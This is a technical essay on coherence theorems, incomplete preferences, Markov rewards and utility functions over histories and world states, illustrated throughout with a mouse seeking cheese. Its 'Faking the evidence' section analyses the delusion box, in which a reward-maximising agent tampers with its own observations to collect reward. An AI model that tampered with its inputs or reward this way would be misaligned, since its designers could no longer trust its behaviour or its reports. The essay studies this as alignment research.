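A mouse with foresight wouldn't pay the first token, because it would know it was going to change its mind. But suppose moving the lever is free and locking it costs a token. The mouse would then pay to lock the lever at "gamble", if it cares enough about the difference. It could have had the same gamble for free by moving the lever and leaving it there.

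Where these arguments work, they support only the as-if claim. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. If he takes every option that costs less than \$500,000 per life and none that costs more than \$600,000, his choices fit a price of either \$510,000 or \$590,000 per life, even if he has never thought of a price.

### Theorems that stop short of the claim

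Writers on AI safety often call such arguments "coherence theorems". The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem they cite establishes that an agent must either act as if it maximizes expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy the axioms fit expected utility | Any link to losses |
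| Dutch book theorems | Beliefs that break the probability rules expose the agent to a sure loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Losses and preferences |
| Wald's complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | A reason for the complete and transitive preferences it assumes |

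A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose. An agent that gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails will trade an apple for a bet that returns 0.8 apples either way, because it values the bet at $0.6\times0.8+0.7\times0.8=1.04$ apples. The loss comes from a flaw in the agent's beliefs, and it would happen whatever the agent wanted the apples for.

Wald's theorem comes closest, and Yudkowsky names it as the real argument behind his examples. Suppose the cheese is at the left or right end of the corridor and the mouse can't smell which. Wherever the cheese is, staying put earns 0.3 and tossing a coin to choose an end earns 0.5 on average. Staying put is therefore dominated, and it isn't the best policy under any probability for "left", because going to the likelier end earns at least 0.5 on average. But the example takes the numbers 0.3 and 0.5 as given. Like Sunehag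 and Hutter's theorem, Wald's derives probabilities for an agent that already has utilities.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a coherence theorem. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, includes any theorem on which an agent must be consistent in some respect "or else penalty Y happens", and Dutch book theorems fit that definition. A reviewer of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* complains that critics focus on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which may not be a coherence theorem. Neither point answers Thornley's objection, because he also covers the theorems with penalties and finds none that penalises every violation of the axioms. Yudkowsky himself says in a footnote that his demonstrations are "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

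Money-pump arguments rest on assumptions about how agents choose over time, so they are not theorems either. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Gustafsson claims that his argument for continuity is only almost a money-pump argument. But his argument against cycles doesn't need completeness, so a mouse with incomplete preferences can still lose tokens if some of its preferences form a cycle.

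### Drifting across a gap

The mouse with a gap has no preference between cheese and a warm nest, and adding a crumb to the cheese doesn't give it one. Suppose it has cheese with a crumb, and an experimenter offers to swap that for the nest, then the nest for plain cheese. The mouse may accept both swaps and end up with plain cheese, which it likes less than what it had at first. If it decides each swap by tossing a fair coin, this happens a quarter of the time.

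Nothing forces the mouse to lose, since it could refuse either swap without going against a preference. Gustafsson therefore looks for a series of offers that compels the loss. He assumes that the agent is cautious: it avoids an option that might turn out worse than the alternative and can't turn out better. Give the mouse cheese with two crumbs, and again let accepting any offer end the series:

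1. Give up one crumb.
2. Give up both crumbs.
3. Swap the cheese and crumbs for a warm nest.
4. Swap the cheese and crumbs for a draughty nest.

At the fourth offer the mouse has a gap, so it might accept or refuse. If it refused the third offer, it could therefore end up with the draughty nest and could not get anything it prefers to the warm one, so it would take the warm nest. The second offer would then be a choice between plain cheese and the warm nest, where the mouse has another gap. If it refused the first offer, it could therefore end up with plain cheese and could not get anything it prefers to cheese with one crumb. The cautious mouse therefore accepts the first offer and gives up a crumb, although it could have kept both crumbs by refusing every offer.

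Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss: the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. In the two-swap case, a mouse that gave up cheese with a crumb for the nest would then refuse plain cheese. The rule also prevents the loss in Gustafsson's series. A mouse that has turned down cheese with one crumb won't take plain cheese at the second offer, and one that has turned down the warm nest won't take the draughty one at the fourth. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to the warm nest or to cheese with both crumbs, so the mouse has no reason to accept it.

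If the mouse's strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers, following the rule never requires it to act against a preference. Suppose it turned down $A$ and now faces $B$ and $C$, and the rule excludes $B$ because $B$ is worse than $A$. Choosing $C$ would go against a preference only if $C$ were worse than $B$. But then, by transitivity, both options would be worse than $A$, and a mouse that foresaw this would have taken $A$.

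That guarantee requires foresight. If the mouse turns down cheese with a crumb in favor of the nest, and the nest unexpectedly floods, it may have to choose between plain cheese and nothing. Both are worse than what it turned down, so the rule forbids both. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) fixes this by having the agent first discard any option that is worse than another still available, and only then consider its past choices to decide among the rest, so the mouse takes the plain cheese.

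Petersen proves that an agent using his rule never follows a plan that is strictly worse than another available plan, even under uncertainty. If the agent uses backward induction, the result is fully general. If it instead picks its favourite plan afresh at each step, the proof assumes that the probability of each event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen also doesn't require full transitivity, and rules out only cycles that contain a strict preference.

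Gustafsson objects to any rule that takes past options into account. On this view, the cheese with a crumb is gone by the time the mouse is in the nest, and letting it influence the next choice is like honouring a sunk cost. This is arguable as an account of rationality, though the mouse can consider past options without giving up anything it prefers. It is weaker as a prediction of what an agent will do, because whether a program consults its past depends on its memory and training, and a list of rejected options is easy to store.

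### Whether the rule fills the gap

A mouse that has turned down cheese with a crumb will always choose the nest over plain cheese, so an observer who missed the earlier choice would think it prefers the nest. If enough such choices accumulated, the rule might protect the mouse only by making it behave as though its preferences were complete.

Petersen argues that this confuses what an agent does with what its preferences permit. He imagines a mule that can't compare hay with water and sets off towards one of them at random. If it heads for the hay, we can soon predict that it will end up there, but we haven't learned that it preferred the hay. For agents that don't know what options may turn up, he proves limits on how far the gaps can close. No gap closes unless new options appear, and even then the number of options that can't be compared with one another caps the closing, however many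 choices the agent faces.

John Wentworth and David Lorell reach the opposite conclusion in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which retracts a view Wentworth published four years earlier. They treat an agent with gaps as a committee in which each member has a veto. Their example is two people sharing a pizza, but it also applies to a mouse with one part that cares about food and another that cares about warmth. The mouse swaps only when both parts approve.

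Suppose the mouse begins half the time with plain cheese and half the time in the nest. If it has cheese, it gets an offer of the nest, and if it has the nest, it gets an offer of cheese with a crumb. It has four plans:

| Plan | Result if it starts with cheese | Result if it starts in the nest |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | cheese | nest |
| Accept only cheese with a crumb | cheese | cheese with a crumb |
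| Accept only the nest | nest | nest |
| Accept both offers | nest | cheese with a crumb |

The mouse's vetoes make it refuse both offers. Accepting both would give it the nest just as often and replace plain cheese with cheese and a crumb, so its two parts have reason to agree in advance to drop their vetoes. If the mouse started with cheese two-thirds of the time, always swapping would make the nest more common than it was without the agreement. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. The mouse accepts the nest half the times it is offered, so it still ends up there a third of the time. Once no such gain is left, they argue, the committee acts as a single utility maximiser.

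The table partly supports both sides. Avoiding the loss rules out only the first plan. Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that the set of functions representing incomplete preferences is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. A function that puts both kinds of cheese above the nest favours the second plan, one that puts the nest on top favours the third, and an average that ranks the nest between the two kinds of cheese favours the fourth. No function in the set favours the first. So some utility function fits whichever of the other three plans the mouse adopts. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects on similar grounds that Petersen's rule only makes the agent fill the gaps in its preferences at the first moment instead of later. But the mouse's preferences don't determine which of the three plans it will adopt, so an observer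 who knows only those preferences can't predict its choice, and the mouse may choose another plan if the experimenter restarts it.

Wentworth and Lorell call their argument a sketch and list several weaknesses. The two parts of the mouse might disagree about which offers are likely, in which case no agreement may suit both. The parts also plan ahead when they make the agreement but ignore the future when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this makes more sense if something else does the planning, such as a designer, evolution or the training process.

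### Pressure towards coherence

An agent may have several ways to avoid losses and still face some pressure to make its preferences more coherent. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways this pressure could act: the agent may notice the waste its incoherence causes and reform itself, its makers may correct it or select against it, or it may lose out to more coherent competitors.

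Rohin Shah points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, which seems to leave nothing to correct. Grace answers that pressure acts on what is inside the agent. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week, upgrades to \$7 for added morning classes, then takes \$1 off for agreeing to go only in the evenings. The user now pays \$6 for no more than the \$5 membership offered. Although some utility function ranks that sequence highest, if the program wants a good membership and a low price but weighs them differently from one decision to the next, it has a reason to change by its own standards. Grace expects it to end up with similar but steadier preferences, rather than coming to prefer that exact sequence of purchases. Agents with steadier preferences waste less effort, so she also expects them to pursue their goals more forcefully.

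Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Grace that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to have these inner preferences. When she defines them, she relies on tendencies to act, which brings back Shah's problem. He compared utility to the health points of a video-game character. Theorems about health points might hold in every game, and people do die if they take enough damage, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn little about livers. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought that a proof that good triage requires health points would be a great advance. Ngo accepted that it could help doctors prioritize patients, but not that it could help explain how organs work. His criticism therefore applies much more to the internal claim than to the as-if claim.

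Shah replied that Grace had assumed the part he doubted. He agreed that if an agent already cares about something, consistency helps it get more of it, but he objected to the step from "this system is very intelligent" to "this system cares about something". Grace then distinguished having goals weakly, meaning having some drive towards some outcomes at least some of the time, from having them strongly, meaning pursuing them consistently. She said that pressure towards coherence could move an agent from weak goals to strong ones. Shah accepted this, and neither claimed to know how strong the pressure is. Grace notes in her essay that people still fall for the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years.

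AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists roughly four conditions that must hold for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely losses must be large enough to matter, the prospect of loss must motivate it, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. Even an agent with circular preferences can fail the third condition, because it might reason that each trade was good and conclude that losing the money was good too.

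### What training has to penalise

Training can correct an agent that doesn't recognize its losing trades, but only if those trades come up during training and the losses lower the reward.

Suppose a designer trains the mouse with the cycle and rewards it for food and leftover tokens. If the mouse never meets all three trades in one episode, the cycle doesn't lower its reward, so training creates no pressure to remove it. If it meets all three once in 10,000 episodes and loses three tokens each time, it loses an average of 0.0003 tokens per episode. A repair that made the mouse even a thousandth of a token worse off in ordinary episodes would then lower its average reward. If the designer rewards only food, the mouse can repeat the cycle forever without lowering its reward, even if it wants the tokens.

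A mouse penalised for the loss could learn to avoid it in different ways. It might drop one of its three preferences, or it might learn never to make a third swap in a row. That habit would stop the original pump, but the mouse could still pay a token at the start of Gustafsson's version, where it makes only one trade.

The mouse with a gap could likewise learn to prefer the nest to cheese, with or without a crumb, or it could learn Thornley's rule. Either would stop it from going from cheese with a crumb to plain cheese, so its training reward may be the same. To tell which it has learned, the experimenter can restart the trained mouse many times and offer it the nest or plain cheese before it has turned anything down. A mouse that prefers the nest will take it every time, apart from slips, while one that has learned the rule still has its gap and may sometimes take the cheese.

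## Choosing between histories, single observations and world states

So far, the utility function has scored whole histories. People who say an agent has a utility function over observations often mean something narrower, that it scores each observation as it arrives. Others think it should score states of the world instead, because a mouse wants cheese, not a record of having smelled it. The choice affects predictions of behavior, since a mouse that wants the smell will fake it if it can, but one that wants cheese has no reason to.

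### When a score for each step is enough

Any utility function over histories yields a reward for each step. Call an observation and the action that follows it a transition, $t$. If $h$ is the history so far, let the reward for $t$ be the utility it adds:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

If the empty history has utility 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, because the intermediate terms cancel. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward hypothesis is then trivially true of any agent that satisfies the four axioms. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, so computing it can require remembering the entire history.

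A Markov reward depends only on the current transition, and this is what most people in reinforcement learning mean by a reward. To find out when one exists, take two possible futures, $A$ and $B$, and put the same transition $t$ in front of each. A reward that depends only on $t$ adds the same amount to both. The transition can therefore change how much the difference between the futures counts, by some factor $\gamma(t)$, but it can't reverse the difference:

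$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)]$$

An axiom about preferences can't mention utilities, so Bowling and colleagues turn this equation into a comparison of lotteries. They move the negative terms across and divide by $1+\gamma(t)$, which makes each side the expected utility of a lottery. The result is their fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. For all $A$, $B$ and $t$, with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1:

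$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

Suppose $t$ is a minute's wait and $\gamma(t)=1$. One lottery gives the mouse an even chance of "wait, then cheese" or "crumbs now", and the other gives it an even chance of "wait, then crumbs" or "cheese now". The mouse has an even chance of waiting in both, and the axiom requires it to be indifferent to which food the wait delays.

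Their Markov reward theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some utility function represents them and has the form

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

To prove this, we set the utility of the empty history to 0 and define $r(t)$ as the utility of $t$ on its own. Taking $B$ in the axiom to be the empty history then gives the formula. Conversely, if $u$ has this form, $r(t)$ cancels when we subtract $u(t\cdot B)$ from $u(t\cdot A)$, which gives the equation in the axiom.

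A three-step history is then worth $r(t_1)+\gamma(t_1)r(t_2)+\gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3)$. If every $\gamma$ is 1, this is the sum of the rewards. A constant $\gamma$ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, in which later rewards count for less. A $\gamma$ of 0 ends an episode, since no reward after it counts.

The theorem fixes $r$ except for a positive scale factor, so rewards have less freedom than utilities. Adding 3 to the utility of every history leaves the mouse's preferences unchanged, but adding 3 to the reward for every step changes them. With $\gamma=1$, a ten-step history gains 30 and a two-step history gains only 6, so the mouse's preferences shift towards longer histories.

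An experimenter can measure $\gamma(t)$ by giving the mouse the same transition twice, since $u(t\cdot t)=r(t)+\gamma(t)r(t)$. If one helping of crumbs is worth 0.4 and two in a row are worth 0.6, then $\gamma(\text{crumbs})=0.5$. Crumbs followed by cheese should therefore be worth $0.4+0.5\times1=0.9$. If the mouse values that meal at 1.2, its preferences violate the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that recovers rewards and discounts from single and repeated transitions, but it assumes the axioms hold. Testing them requires mixed sequences, such as crumbs then cheese.

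### Cheese exactly once

Suppose the mouse's goal is to eat cheese exactly once. Histories with one piece of cheese have utility 1 and all others have utility 0. This satisfies the first four axioms, but no Markov reward expresses it.

One piece on its own is worth 1, so $r(\text{cheese})=1$. Two pieces are worth 0, so $0=1+\gamma(\text{cheese})\times1$, which makes $\gamma(\text{cheese})=-1$. A negative factor means that eating the first piece reverses the mouse's ranking of what comes next, so it then prefers nothing to cheese. Even if negative factors were allowed, the goal still couldn't be represented this way, because three pieces would be worth $1+(-1)\times0=1$ when they should be worth 0.

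The designer can fix this by adding a count to the observation, so that the mouse sees how many pieces it has already eaten. The mouse then gets +1 for the first piece, −1 for the second and 0 for any more, with $\gamma=1$ throughout. Its total reward is 1 if it eats exactly one piece and 0 otherwise. The designer could instead keep the count and base the rewards on it, but the rewards may then no longer be a function of the mouse's own observations.

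Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a general way to decide what such a record must contain. Pitis treats two histories as equivalent if they end in the same state and the agent ranks the possible continuations the same way after both. For this mouse, the record needs only three values: none, one, and two or more. Other goals need far longer records, and Pitis notes that there may be uncountably many classes of equivalent histories even when the environment has finitely many states.

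Someone who claims that an agent maximises a reward per step should therefore say what each observation includes. If an observation may include a full record of the past, this claim is no stronger than the claim about histories.

### Discounts that depend on the step

The theorem lets $\gamma$ vary between transitions, while most reinforcement learning uses a single constant. Pitis gives an example where a constant $\gamma$ fails. Someone walks forever along a cliff that has a high, a middle and a low path, and can climb down a level but never back up. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100.

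Suppose that going down to the low path as fast as possible is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle one, and that first walking one step along the current path lowers each value by 10. With $\gamma=0.9$, the reward for a step along the high path must be $60-0.9\times70=-3$, so staying there forever is worth $-3/(1-0.9)=-30$. The same calculation for the middle path gives −2 per step and −20 in total. These rewards rank staying on the middle path above staying on the high one, but the preferences rank them the other way. Pitis proves that no constant discount below 1 fits these preferences.

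Separate discounts for the two paths do fit them. If each step along the high path earns 25 and multiplies everything after it by 0.5, staying forever is worth $25+0.5\times50=50$, and staying one step before descending is worth $25+0.5\times70=60$. On the middle path, a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875 work.

This matters for anyone inferring goals from behaviour. Pitis shows that a unique constant-discount reward function always gives the best plans their correct utility, though it may misjudge the others. An observer who only sees a walker head for the low path can't detect the error. The error shows up when something blocks the way down and the walker has to choose between the high and middle paths.

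Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, place such goals on a scale, according to how much of the past the agent can ignore:

| Condition, added to the four axioms | Form of the utility |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness: the past never changes the ranking of futures from the same state | $r(t)+m(t)u(h)$, with $m(t)$ positive |
| Additivity: the past doesn't change how much those futures matter either | $r(t)+u(h)$ |
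| Path-obliviousness: only the first and last states matter | $\phi(\text{last})-\phi(\text{first})$ |

Chess is an example of path-obliviousness, because a win counts the same whatever moves led to it. Gymnastics is not path-oblivious, because the judges score the whole routine.

Memorylessness differs slightly from the fifth axiom. A snack that doubled the mouse's enjoyment of every later meal would have $m=2$, which memorylessness permits but Bowling and colleagues exclude. Pitis also permits factors above 1, as long as there is still discounting in the long run. A $\gamma$ of 0 satisfies the fifth axiom but not memorylessness, because after such a step the mouse no longer cares which future it gets.

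### Lists of acceptable policies

A designer may find it easier to say which behaviour is acceptable than to rank histories. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) lets the designer pick a set of acceptable policies, each of which assigns one action to every state. A reward function expresses that set if every policy in it is optimal and every other policy is worse.

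Suppose the mouse passes through two rooms and can turn left or right in each. The designer will accept only "left, then right" and "right, then left". No Markov reward can express this. If both policies are optimal, then left and right must both be optimal in each room, so "left, then left" is optimal too. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) uses the same two-state example.

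*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states that a Markov reward can make a given set of policies optimal, and no others, if and only if the set consists of every policy that chooses only from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. No Markov reward can express "always go in the same direction", because the action permitted in one state depends on the actions chosen in others. "Play rock, paper and scissors equally often" also fails, because if the mixture is optimal, playing rock every time is optimal too.

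Abel and colleagues also consider a looser standard, on which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each is worth more than every unacceptable one. Suppose the designer rejects only "right, then right". A reward of 1 for each left turn and 0 for each right turn meets the looser standard, because it gives the acceptable policies totals of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one 0. No reward meets the stricter standard, because any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes the fourth equally good as well. Abel and colleagues provide algorithms that quickly find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

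The two-room example violates the fifth axiom, but recording the first turn fixes the problem. That kind of fix doesn't work for another counterexample. Suppose the mouse stays in the first room forever, but the designer also requires that it would turn left if it were ever in the second. Two mice that stay in the first room and differ only in what they would do in the second have identical histories, so any utility function over histories must assign them the same utility, however much the observations record. This also limits the general claim, because some goals concern what an agent is disposed to do, which its history may never reveal.

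### Smelling cheese and having cheese

Abel and Ho note that if an agent only receives observations, whatever it wants must show up in how it steers them. This seems to imply that the agent can care only about its own experience. Peter de Blanc raises this worry about his own assumptions in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), which defines utility over sequences of perceptions. He compares defining utility this way to assuming that a person cares about perceiving family and friends but not about the people themselves.

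The worry applies to functions of observations alone. It mostly disappears once the function ranges over histories, which include actions. Let $s$ be the state of the world, such as whether the mouse has cheese within reach, and let $u(s)$ be its utility. For an agent with a fixed prior, meaning fixed initial probabilities for how the world might be and behave, the expected utility of any policy is

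$$E[u(s)]=\sum_h \Pr(h)\sum_s \Pr(s\mid h)\,u(s)=\sum_h \Pr(h)\,w(h)$$

where $w(h)=E[u(s)\mid h]$ is the utility the agent expects from the world, given that history. So $w$ is a utility function over histories that ranks every policy exactly as $u$ does. The policy affects how likely each history is, but once we know the history, including the actions, the policy tells us nothing more about the world. That is why $w$ stays the same whichever policy the agent follows.

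For example, suppose the mouse can either approach the end of the corridor or spray a cheese scent on its own nose. If it approaches, it smells cheese half the time, and when it does, the chance that cheese is within reach is 0.9. If it sprays, it always smells cheese, but the chance that cheese is within reach is only 0.1.

| History | Probability after that action | Score from the smell alone | $w$ |
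|---|---|---|---|
| approach, smell | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| approach, no smell | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| spray, smell | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

A mouse that maximises the smell score gets 0.5 on average by approaching and 1 by spraying, so it sprays. A mouse that maximises $w$ gets 0.45 by approaching and 0.1 by spraying, so it approaches. Both maximise a utility function over histories, but only the first mouse's function ignores the action.

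This case is simple enough that a reward per step can reproduce $w$ if spraying has a reward of 0.1 and a $\gamma$ of 0, so that no later smell counts. But then any real cheese the mouse found an hour later wouldn't count either. A mouse that lives longer needs a record of the spraying instead.

A drawback of the rewriting is that $w$ mixes what the agent wants with what it believes. A second mouse might give cheese a probability of 0.5 after either way of getting the smell, but value it at 1.8 after an approach and 0.2 after a spray. Its $w$ would be identical to the first mouse's. Savage avoided this problem by assuming in his axioms that a prize is worth the same wherever the agent finds it. So an observer who recovers $w$ has a utility function over histories, but can't yet say what the mouse wants from the world.

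Some differences in the world also can't affect $w$. If someone swaps the cheese for a perfect fake, and nothing the mouse ever observes reveals the swap, its history is the same as with real cheese. This doesn't make the mouse's choices any worse, because it could never have acted differently in the two cases, but a designer who wanted real cheese would still have reason to care about the swap.

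### Faking the evidence

Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should score its own history instead of receiving a reward from outside, and he called such agents observation-utility maximisers. The name can mislead, because their utility functions cover actions as well as observations. They therefore include both the mouse that maximises $w$ and the mouse that sprays its nose. Dewey objected to agents that maximise a reward they receive. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reports Dewey's argument that such agents will alter their environment to get the reward, whether or not this achieves what their designers wanted.

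Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalized tampering as the delusion box. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a function $d$ that changes its observations. If the environment sends $o_e$, the agent receives $d(o_e)$. Hibbard compares the box to experiments in which rats neglected to eat in order to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

For an agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1, the argument goes as follows. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $r$ the average reward it can earn honestly if it does. Using the box gives it a reward of 1 whenever the box exists, so this is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $rP+(1-P)$, on the generous assumption that the agent would earn full reward in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better whenever

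$$P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If honest work earns 0.6 on average, the agent uses the box once it is about 71% sure that the box exists, and it can become as sure as we like by exploring. Ring and Orseau make similar arguments about agents that want to reach a goal defined by their observations and agents that want to predict their next observation. But agents that seek knowledge don't consistently choose the box. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

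His remedy is to compute utility in two stages. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then applies the utility function to states of that model. If the history leaves the state uncertain, the agent averages over the possible states, as in $w$.

He tests the idea on a small example. The environment has three hidden switches, which run through a cycle of seven settings with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent can see two of the switches and gets utility 1 whenever one of its actions matches the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, but then it can't check whether the cycle has slipped, and after 69 steps there is only an even chance that it hasn't. Overwriting would make the agent's guesses about the third switch worse and lower its expected utility, so it doesn't do it.

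Hibbard's demonstration is by example and depends on the agent needing the information. He notes that in an environment with no randomness, an agent that has learned an accurate model places no higher value on further observations. A mouse that cares about cheese has no reason to fake the smell as a substitute, but once it has eaten and has nothing left to look for, it also has no reason to keep its nose clean. A utility function over the world removes one motive for tampering, but the agent values accurate sensors only while it needs the information they provide.

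Hibbard's procedure also differs from the calculation of $w$ in that the agent adopts the single most probable model of its environment. A mouse that thinks a cupboard is full with probability 0.6 and empty with probability 0.4 would then treat it as full and see no point in looking. If the mouse instead weighted both possibilities by their probabilities, as in the calculation of $w$, it would value the cupboard at 0.6 and might look before walking over. World goals are exactly equivalent to goals over histories only when the agent weights the possibilities in this way.

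### When beliefs change

Ordinary learning doesn't change $w$. If the mouse finds a notice that the corridor smells of cheese because of a factory next door, "approach, notice, smell" is a different history with a lower number, and the prior already determines how much lower.

Two mice that have behaved identically can start to behave differently when their beliefs change in some way other than by updating the prior. An engineer might edit the beliefs, further training might alter them, or the mice might meet a possibility to which they had given no probability. Suppose that, in one of these ways, both mice come to believe that spraying attracts a friend who brings cheese 80% of the time. A mouse that stores $u$ and computes $w$ from its current beliefs will now spray, because 0.8 is more than 0.45, while a mouse that stores the old table of $w$ will go on approaching.

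An experimenter can use this as a test if they can change the agent's beliefs without changing its goals. Offering the spray and seeing whether the mouse uses it is simpler but not enough on its own, because a mouse that sprays may want cheese and be mistaken about how to get it. The experimenter also needs evidence of the mouse's beliefs, such as its bets on where the cheese is.

Storing $u$ raises a different difficulty when the mouse's model of the world changes so much that it no longer contains the old states. Hibbard's designer writes the utility function before the agent has learned anything, so the function consists of descriptions that the agent must match to parts of whatever model it learns. In one of his examples, utility is 1 when a particular man, John Smith, is healthy. The agent has to find parts of its model that fit "John Smith" and "healthy". It may find no match, or the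 match may change as it keeps learning.

In 2011 de Blanc named this situation an ontological crisis. He considered translating the utility function by matching states of the old model to states of the new one that lead to similar outcomes. Suppose the mouse's old model contained only "cheese" and "no cheese", and its new one also contains wax models of cheese, for which the old function has no entry. If "cheese" used to lead to a full stomach and wax does not, this method matches wax with "no cheese". But if the mouse mostly sat and smelled its cheese, the same method might match wax with "cheese", provided the wax smells right. The old preferences don't determine which translation is correct, so someone who attributes a goal about the world to an agent should say which model of the world the goal refers to.

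### Histories that never end, and histories that stop

Utility functions over histories raise their own difficulties when a history has no last step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study these difficulties by generalising AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers a vast class of computable hypotheses about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over finite and infinite histories.

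They show that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. This condition, which differs from the continuity axiom, requires that as a history gets longer, the utilities of its best and worst possible continuations converge. Discounted rewards satisfy it if they are bounded, because rewards in the distant future add little to the total. The goal "cheese exactly once" does not satisfy it if the mouse lives forever, because even after a long history with exactly one piece, a second piece could still violate the goal.

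Wyeth and Hutter give an example of what can go wrong without continuity. Suppose a mouse has a cheese that ripens, so that eating it at step $t$ is worth $1-1/t$. Whenever the mouse plans to eat, waiting one more step would be better, but if it waits forever it gets 0. The utility function is well defined but has no optimal policy. We could not identify the mouse's goal by looking for the function its behaviour maximises, because no behaviour maximises this function.

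Some histories also stop early, because many of the hypotheses that AIXI considers predict observations only up to some point. Researchers have usually interpreted this as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it may instead mean only that the hypothesis makes no further predictions, which leaves the agent ignorant of what comes next.

The two readings can recommend different actions. In one of their examples, which we can give to the mouse, a safe nibble earns 1 at every step. A grab earns 2, but each grab has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the mouse gets anything. The reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$. Nibbling forever is worth 1. If an ended history earns nothing more, grabbing forever is worth

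$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\times2^{-t}\times2^{-t}=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

so the mouse should nibble. If the end of the history is mere ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter's rule is to assume the worst continuation that is possible. The lowest reward here is 1, so the missing steps still earn 1 each, the value of grabbing rises to 4/3, and the mouse should grab. The two rules agree when 0 is a possible reward and none is negative. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the gaps in these predictions tend to coincide with death, and they don't think ignorance by itself justifies assuming the worst. Either way, a utility function for an agent that might be switched off is incomplete until it gives a value to the histories in which that happens.

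### Utilities for events

All these versions assign utility to something complete, either a whole history or a full state of the world. In a 2020 essay against the usual picture of utility functions, Abram Demski objected that a real agent can't represent a complete world, let alone compute a utility from one. One of his examples is the goal of pressing a button at some time in an endless future. After any finite time without a press, the agent may still press the button later, so no calculation using only a finite part of the history can establish that the goal has failed.

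Demski's alternative is a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965 and for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem. Utilities in this theory attach to events, which are ways the world might be, described in as much or as little detail as the agent likes. "There is cheese on the left", "I smell cheese" and "I press the button some day" are all events. The rule connecting them is that the utility of an event is the average of the utilities of its parts, weighted by probability. For two events $X$ and $Y$ that can't both happen:

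$$U(X\text{ or }Y)=\frac{\Pr(X)U(X)+\Pr(Y)U(Y)}{\Pr(X)+\Pr(Y)}$$

Suppose the mouse has a 0.3 chance of cheese tonight, with utility 1, and a 0.2 chance of crumbs, with utility 0.4. Then "I eat tonight" has utility $(0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.4)/0.5 = 0.76$. The theory does not require a smallest, fully detailed event, so the mouse can have coherent utilities without assigning any to complete worlds.

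The theory also lets one preference ordering include both observations and facts about the world. An agent that cares only about cheese might assign utility 1 to "I have cheese" and 0.9 to "I approached and smelled cheese", because the latter makes cheese likely. The function $w$ also assigned 0.9 to that history, so $w(h)$ is the Jeffrey utility of the event that $h$ happens.

The theory doesn't solve every problem with endless futures. The mouse with the ripening cheese can assign a utility to "I eat it eventually", but this doesn't determine when it should eat.

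Preferences over events also reveal less about beliefs than Savage's preferences over acts do. Suppose "cheese" and "no cheese" each have probability 0.5, with utilities 1 and −1. Now replace every probability $\Pr(X)$ by $\Pr(X)(1+U(X)/2)$ and every utility $U(X)$ by $U(X)/(1+U(X)/2)$:

| Event | First probability | First utility | Second probability | Second utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheese | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
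| no cheese | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| either | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

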